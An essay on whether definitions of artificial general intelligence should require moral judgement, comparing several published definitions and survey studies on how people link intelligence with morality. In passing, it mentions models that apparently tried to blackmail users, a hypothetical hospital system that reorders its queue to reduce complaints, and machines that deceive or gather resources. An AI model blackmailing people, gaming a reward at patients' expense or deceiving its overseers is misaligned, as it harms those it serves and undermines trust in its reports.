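According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant machines that could be used in place of human intelligence in almost any operation that needed it. Shane Legg independently came up with the term in 2001. He later co-wrote the formula for universal intelligence, and he is a co-author of two of the definitions below.

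OpenAI's Charter (2018) defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition does not require the system to have moral judgement. The Charter's ethical aims, such as making sure that AGI benefits everybody, are duties of the company.

In *Position: Levels of AGI* (2024), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do, with a separate scale for autonomy. A "Competent AGI" does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the median skilled adult. They suggest testing social intelligence, among other things, but don't mention moral judgement. The first of their six principles, as listed by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, is to focus on capabilities, not processes.

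In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as a machine that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took ten broad abilities, such as reasoning and working memory, from a psychological theory that draws on more than a century of mental testing. Each ability is worth 10 per cent, and a machine that scores 100 per cent is an AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. One of their many small tests concerns morality.

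Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, list ten "faculties" and propose comparing machines' performance on each with that of a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. One faculty is social cognition, which covers reading people's expressions, working out what they believe and want, following social norms, cooperating and negotiating. It also includes deceiving and persuading people, which Burnell and colleagues note could be harmful. Moral judgement isn't on the list, although Julia Haas, who led the proposal for testing moral competence in language models, is among the contributors.

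In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks claimed in *Nature* that some machines are already generally intelligent. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes much of their argument. They start from a common informal definition, by which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can.

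| Definition | What a machine must do | Moral judgement | Social cognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's Charter** | Act with great autonomy and outperform people at most economically valuable work | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| **Morris and colleagues** | Match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | Not mentioned | Suggested as something to test |
| **Hendrycks and colleagues** | Match a well-educated adult on ten abilities | One small test | Several small tests |
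| **Burnell and colleagues** | Match people on ten faculties | Not on the list | One of the ten faculties |
| **The *Nature* article** | Do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can | Not in the definition | Not in the definition |

### What follows from "all cognitive tasks"

A definition needn't mention morality to require it. Suppose we drop the "most" and "almost" from these definitions:

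1. An AGI can do every cognitive task at least as well as people can.
2. Judging moral cases is a cognitive task.
3. Therefore an AGI can judge moral cases at least as well as people can.

Someone who thinks moral judgements express feelings might reject the second line. But deciding who should see a doctor first involves predicting who will get worse, noticing which facts matter and comparing them. Even Hume would attribute much of that to reason. A machine could also do the task as well as people do without sharing their feelings.

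The conclusion is weaker than it may look, because matching people includes matching their moral failings. If the standard is the median adult, a machine judged in a slave-owning town could meet it while seeing nothing wrong with slavery.

It also matters whether examiners consider how a machine reached its answers. Morris and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues consider what a system can do, not how it does it. Haas and her colleagues deny that a right answer shows moral competence if the system reached it for the wrong reasons. The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a more general version of this objection in the comments on Daily Nous. He says that a big enough look-up table could handle any task that involves typing, but nobody would call the table intelligent.

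In practice, good tests can narrow this gap. Burnell and colleagues want examiners to keep their questions private and vary the format, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions in case a company has trained its model on the originals. These precautions would catch a system that relied only on a patient's postcode. So if "every cognitive task" includes unfamiliar moral cases, an AGI needs something close to moral competence.

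A definition of general intelligence doesn't need to include moral motivation. The hospital system with the complaints setting can identify the right patient, and does so whenever a nurse asks, but it then sends in somebody else. Burnell and colleagues similarly class a machine's alignment with human values as one of its "propensities", meaning what it tends to do, and leave these out of their list of abilities.

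Testing whether someone would behave well measures their tendencies, not their abilities. Kant's shopkeeper is able to give honest change, whether or not he would still do so when he could cheat safely. One could therefore reject the objection that behaving well is also a task, and that a machine that can't return lost wallets, as people do, hasn't matched them. Motivational internalists would deny that a machine could sincerely make a moral judgement without being motivated by it, but the examiners count correct answers, which a machine could give insincerely.

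### Does general intelligence require autonomy?

Moral agency doesn't follow either, and the *Nature* article says so almost directly. It accepts that language models don't set their own goals or start work unprompted, but replies that "intelligence does not require autonomy". It compares the models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as something that gives accurate answers only when asked. According to Will Conner, a commenter on Daily Nous, the article adds that autonomy matters for moral responsibility but isn't part of intelligence.

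Conner doesn't think the comparison answers the objection. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to apply knowledge from one field in another, form new goals when its situation changes, and adapt as it pursues them. The oracle does none of this, so calling it generally intelligent assumes what the authors need to prove. Another commenter asks whether models that have apparently tried to blackmail their users already have goals of their own.

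Conner is right that the oracle example can't settle the question by itself. But even if general intelligence requires forming new goals, a machine could form them without being morally responsible. A crow that gives up on one bin and tries another has changed its plan, but we don't hold it morally responsible for what it does. OpenAI's Charter requires a high degree of autonomy, but a machine could work unsupervised for years while its makers remained responsible for its actions.

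*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds a related gap in the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which leaves out autonomous agency and doesn't make clear whether performing well when prompted is enough. In a hospital, a patient's life could depend on whether a system acts unprompted. Excellent moral advice given only on request is of little use to the woman with sepsis if nobody thinks to ask about her.

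### How "most" lets morality drop out

None of the five definitions literally requires the ability to do every cognitive task. If a definition requires only "most" or "almost all" tasks, the argument that general intelligence requires moral competence fails at its first premise, because moral judgement could be among the exceptions.

Whether a machine without moral judgement can do almost every cognitive task depends on how we count the tasks. Suppose examiners list a hundred tasks, one of which is "judging moral cases". A machine that could do the other 99 could do almost all of them. Now suppose the examiners split moral judgement into twenty tasks, such as deciding whom to treat first, whether to report a child's bruises and what to tell a dying man, and keep the list at a hundred. The same machine might manage only 80. It would be no less capable than before, but nobody would say it could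 do almost everything.

A fixed list of abilities avoids this vagueness, but its weights can mean that moral failure hardly affects the total score. In the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, general knowledge counts for 10 per cent of the total, including 2 per cent for common sense. To earn that 2 per cent, a machine must score over 85 per cent on a test of everyday physical reasoning and over 80 per cent on the commonsense section of ETHICS, which tests everyday moral judgement. More capable models tend to do better on this section. A sample question is whether people would typically get mad if they found out that somebody had burned children for fun.

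A machine that failed only the moral test would lose the whole 2 per cent, because there is no partial credit. It would lose the same amount for failing calculus and twice as much for inventing facts. Strictly, a machine that scores 98 per cent isn't an AGI, so this definition does require some moral competence. But most people who saw that score would probably consider the machine practically an AGI.

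They also couldn't tell from the score what had gone wrong, because a machine that couldn't do calculus would get 98 per cent too. Even the mark for common sense wouldn't help, since a machine that understood morality perfectly but didn't know that glass bottles break would also get zero.

The moral test is also easy. GPT-4 got full marks for common sense but only 27 per cent overall. As the sample question suggests, a machine can do well by predicting what makes people angry, without judging anything for itself.

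A different kind of average might seem to help. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as being good enough in every area, on the grounds that an extreme weakness in one area usually impairs a person badly. It therefore varies how far strong abilities can make up for weak ones. The standard formula for such averages is:

M = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The x's are a machine's scores for n abilities. When p is 1, M is the ordinary average. When p is −1, M is the harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply.

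Using the harmonic mean hardly changes the result for the machine that failed only the moral test. It has nine perfect scores and 80 per cent for general knowledge, so its ordinary average is 98 per cent and its harmonic mean is 97.6. If moral judgement were an eleventh ability, and the machine scored 10 per cent for it and 100 per cent for everything else, its ordinary average would be about 92 per cent and its harmonic mean only 55. A stricter average therefore penalises moral failure heavily only if moral judgement is listed as a separate ability.

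Defenders of the lists can reply that moral judgement doesn't need its own place, because it is made up of knowledge, reasoning and understanding other minds, which the lists already cover. But Burnell and colleagues give problem solving and social cognition their own places even though these also combine simpler faculties. They do so because examiners need to know how well a system can use several faculties together, and the same reason applies to moral judgement. A skilful con artist might score very highly on every part of social cognition, especially deception, and we still wouldn't know whether he could recognise an unfair contract.

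### Reasons to include moral judgement

Much human work requires moral judgement, including work that doesn't sound moral. A teacher has to decide whether to believe a pupil's excuse, and a manager whether a joke was bullying. An accountant may have to choose between doing what a client wants and describing the client's finances honestly. These judgements are hard to separate from the rest of the job, so a machine without moral competence couldn't simply leave them to somebody else, and it might not recognise when one was needed.

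Burnell and colleagues chose their ten faculties for a similar reason. They think a system with a serious weakness in any of them would probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. By that standard, moral judgement belongs on the list as much as attention or memory does. The argument is weaker for OpenAI's definition, because a machine could outperform people at most economically valuable work and still be very bad at the rest.

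Leaving moral judgement out of the definition also makes it easier to exaggerate what a machine can do. If a company announces that its machine can do whatever a person can, a hospital manager may reasonably expect it to notice what any sensible nurse would, including moral problems. If the company's definition never covered moral judgement, the manager will have been misled, even though the machine passed every test.

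The philosopher Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, makes a related argument. The *Nature* article defines general intelligence by comparison with people, but it calls the objection that machines lack bodies anthropocentric. Story finds this puzzling, since the article's own definition is anthropocentric. By the same reasoning, somebody who measures machines against people can't leave out moral judgement merely because it is a human concern.

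### Reasons to leave it out

The usual worry about including morality is that a brilliant but ruthless machine would no longer count as an AGI. Some people use the term to mark the point where machines might deceive us, gather resources and outwit us. If safety rules applied only to AGI, a company could avoid them under such a definition by building a machine with poor moral judgement.

This objection is strong against requiring moral *motivation* but much weaker against requiring moral *competence*, because a ruthless machine may understand morality very well. Dung's professor who doesn't care about cruelty would pass any written test, and so would a paperclip maximiser that had learned the same material. The only dangerous machines that a competence requirement would exclude from the definition are those that don't understand morality.

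Lawmakers could also avoid the problem by not relying on one word. Hendrycks and colleagues give separate names to several kinds of machine that might arrive before or after AGI, including "Pandemic AI", which could design new pathogens, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could attack power grids. A rule about machines that can design new pathogens would apply whether or not those machines could tell right from wrong.

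A harder problem is that people disagree about the answers to moral questions. Examiners can mark a calculus question without considering the student's culture, but they can't do the same for a question about whether a doctor should lie to comfort a dying man. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral. A test limited to cases on which nearly everyone agrees, such as burning children for fun, would be a poor measure of judgement in the hardest cases. If the test included harder cases, whoever marked it would be enforcing a particular moral view.

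This is a reason not to make passing one moral test a requirement for a label that people all over the world use, but it doesn't rule out testing moral competence. Examiners who would reach different verdicts can still agree that a patient's postcode is irrelevant, or that a good answer must mention a risk of death.

A single label or score also hides which part failed. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a machine could score 90 per cent overall but zero for storing new memories, a kind of amnesia that the total would conceal. They recommend publishing the whole profile. A machine that couldn't tell right from wrong would have a comparable defect, but in their profile it would appear only as a slightly lower mark for general knowledge.

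### What people infer from "intelligent"

Researchers can define intelligence however they like, but other people may not follow the definition. Myers and Everett tested this in nine studies with 3,895 participants, most of them British. They preregistered all nine, recording their plans before they collected the data.

In the five main studies, participants read about either an imaginary AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. In one study, they read that experts had found the agent's intelligence to be either extremely high or very low. Participants expected the intelligent agent to be more moral, and the difference in intelligence accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in their ratings. Descriptions of the agent's morality had a similar effect on how intelligent participants thought it was, and they considered Tom particularly stupid when he was described as immoral.

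These participants might have had a broad idea of intelligence. So in three later studies, Myers and Everett told people to think only of the agent's ability to achieve its goals, whatever they were, which is close to what Bostrom means by intelligence. They also asked separately about moral competence, which covered how well the agent understood moral norms, predicted good and bad outcomes, and explained its judgements, and moral motivation, which covered how much it cared about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair.

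| Study | Effect of intelligence on expected moral competence | Effect of intelligence on expected moral motivation |
|---|---|---|
| **2a** (353 people): the agent's intelligence is high or low | ηp² = 0.50 | ηp² = 0.16 |
| **2b** (362 people): a breakthrough makes the agent far more intelligent | About 2.4 points higher on a seven-point scale | d = 1.07 for the AI, 0.56 for Tom |
| **3** (365 people): participants say how much such a breakthrough would change the agent | d = 1.25 for both | d = 0.92 for the AI, 0.89 for Tom |

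Here ηp² (partial eta squared) is the share of the variation that intelligence explains once we set aside the study's other factors, and d is the size of a change in standard deviations. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.8 large. People therefore expected a machine that was better at reaching its goals to understand morality much better and to care about it more.

They also expected to trust the AI more. In the last study, they predicted that trustworthiness would rise by 0.78 of a standard deviation for the AI but only 0.22 for Tom. Expected motivation predicted trust better than expected competence did. The same participants also thought the breakthrough would make the AI more dangerous, though the direction of this effect varied across the other studies.

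Some of the effect may be reasonable, because in several of the studies the agent started with very low intelligence, and a machine that isn't intelligent enough to know people exist can't care about them. However, two pilot studies began with an AI about as capable as current models, and participants still expected it to become more moral as its intelligence increased. Another weakness is that one of the three questions about motivation asked whether the agent was unbiased, which some participants may have taken to be about accuracy. The studies also measured what people said about imaginary agents, not how they behave with real ones.

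Myers and Everett worry that people might draw roughly the right conclusion about today's models for the wrong reason. Deployed models may behave well because developers put a great deal of effort into training them to. If the public and politicians think good behaviour comes with intelligence, they may stop demanding the work that produces it. Myers and Everett don't claim to have shown that the orthogonality thesis is true.

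Participants who had just read that "intelligence" meant only the ability to reach goals still expected a more intelligent AI to be kinder, so a narrow definition in a footnote of a technical paper is unlikely to prevent that inference. Adding moral judgement to the definition of AGI might even make the problem worse, because people who hear that a machine has good moral judgement may assume that it also has good intentions. The studies didn't compare "intelligent" with a more neutral word such as "capable", so we don't know whether changing the word would help.

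### Separate reports and artificial wisdom

A company could avoid some of this confusion by separately reporting its system's general ability, its moral competence, and how it tends to behave when nobody is checking. A hospital might then learn that a system diagnosed illness better than 99 per cent of people, judged moral cases about as well as the median nurse, and reordered the queue when examiners rewarded it for reducing complaints. No single score could convey all three findings, and the last might lead the hospital to choose another system. Burnell and colleagues also insist that tests of general faculties can't replace trying out a system in the place where it will work.

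The drawback of reporting moral results separately is that people may remember only the more impressive number. A company could announce an AGI on its front page and put the moral results in an appendix, and few of its customers would know about them.

Other researchers would rather aim for wisdom in machines. In 2020 the psychiatrist Dilip Jeste and colleagues proposed "artificial wisdom" as the goal, arguing that wisdom has more to do with human well-being than intelligence does. They counted compassion and self-reflection as parts of wisdom. In 2024 Samuel Johnson and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Melanie Mitchell, also suggested building wise machines, but they emphasised metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking, for example by recognising the limits of one's knowledge and considering other points of view.

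"Wisdom" has the advantage that most people already take it to include good values, so they would not call a ruthless machine wise just because it was good at achieving its goals. Using this term, researchers could also keep "intelligence" for ability alone and describe a machine as highly intelligent but not at all wise.

But the two proposals differ. Jeste's list includes compassion, which is partly a matter of motivation. A machine could have excellent metacognition without caring about anybody, and Burnell and colleagues already include metacognition among their ten faculties. A machine that was wise in Johnson's sense might recognise that it was unsure whether the woman had sepsis, consider how the queue looked to her, and still put the man first to avoid a complaint. If companies started to advertise artificial wisdom, buyers would have to ask which kind the companies meant, and would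 probably trust a "wise" machine even more readily than an intelligent one.
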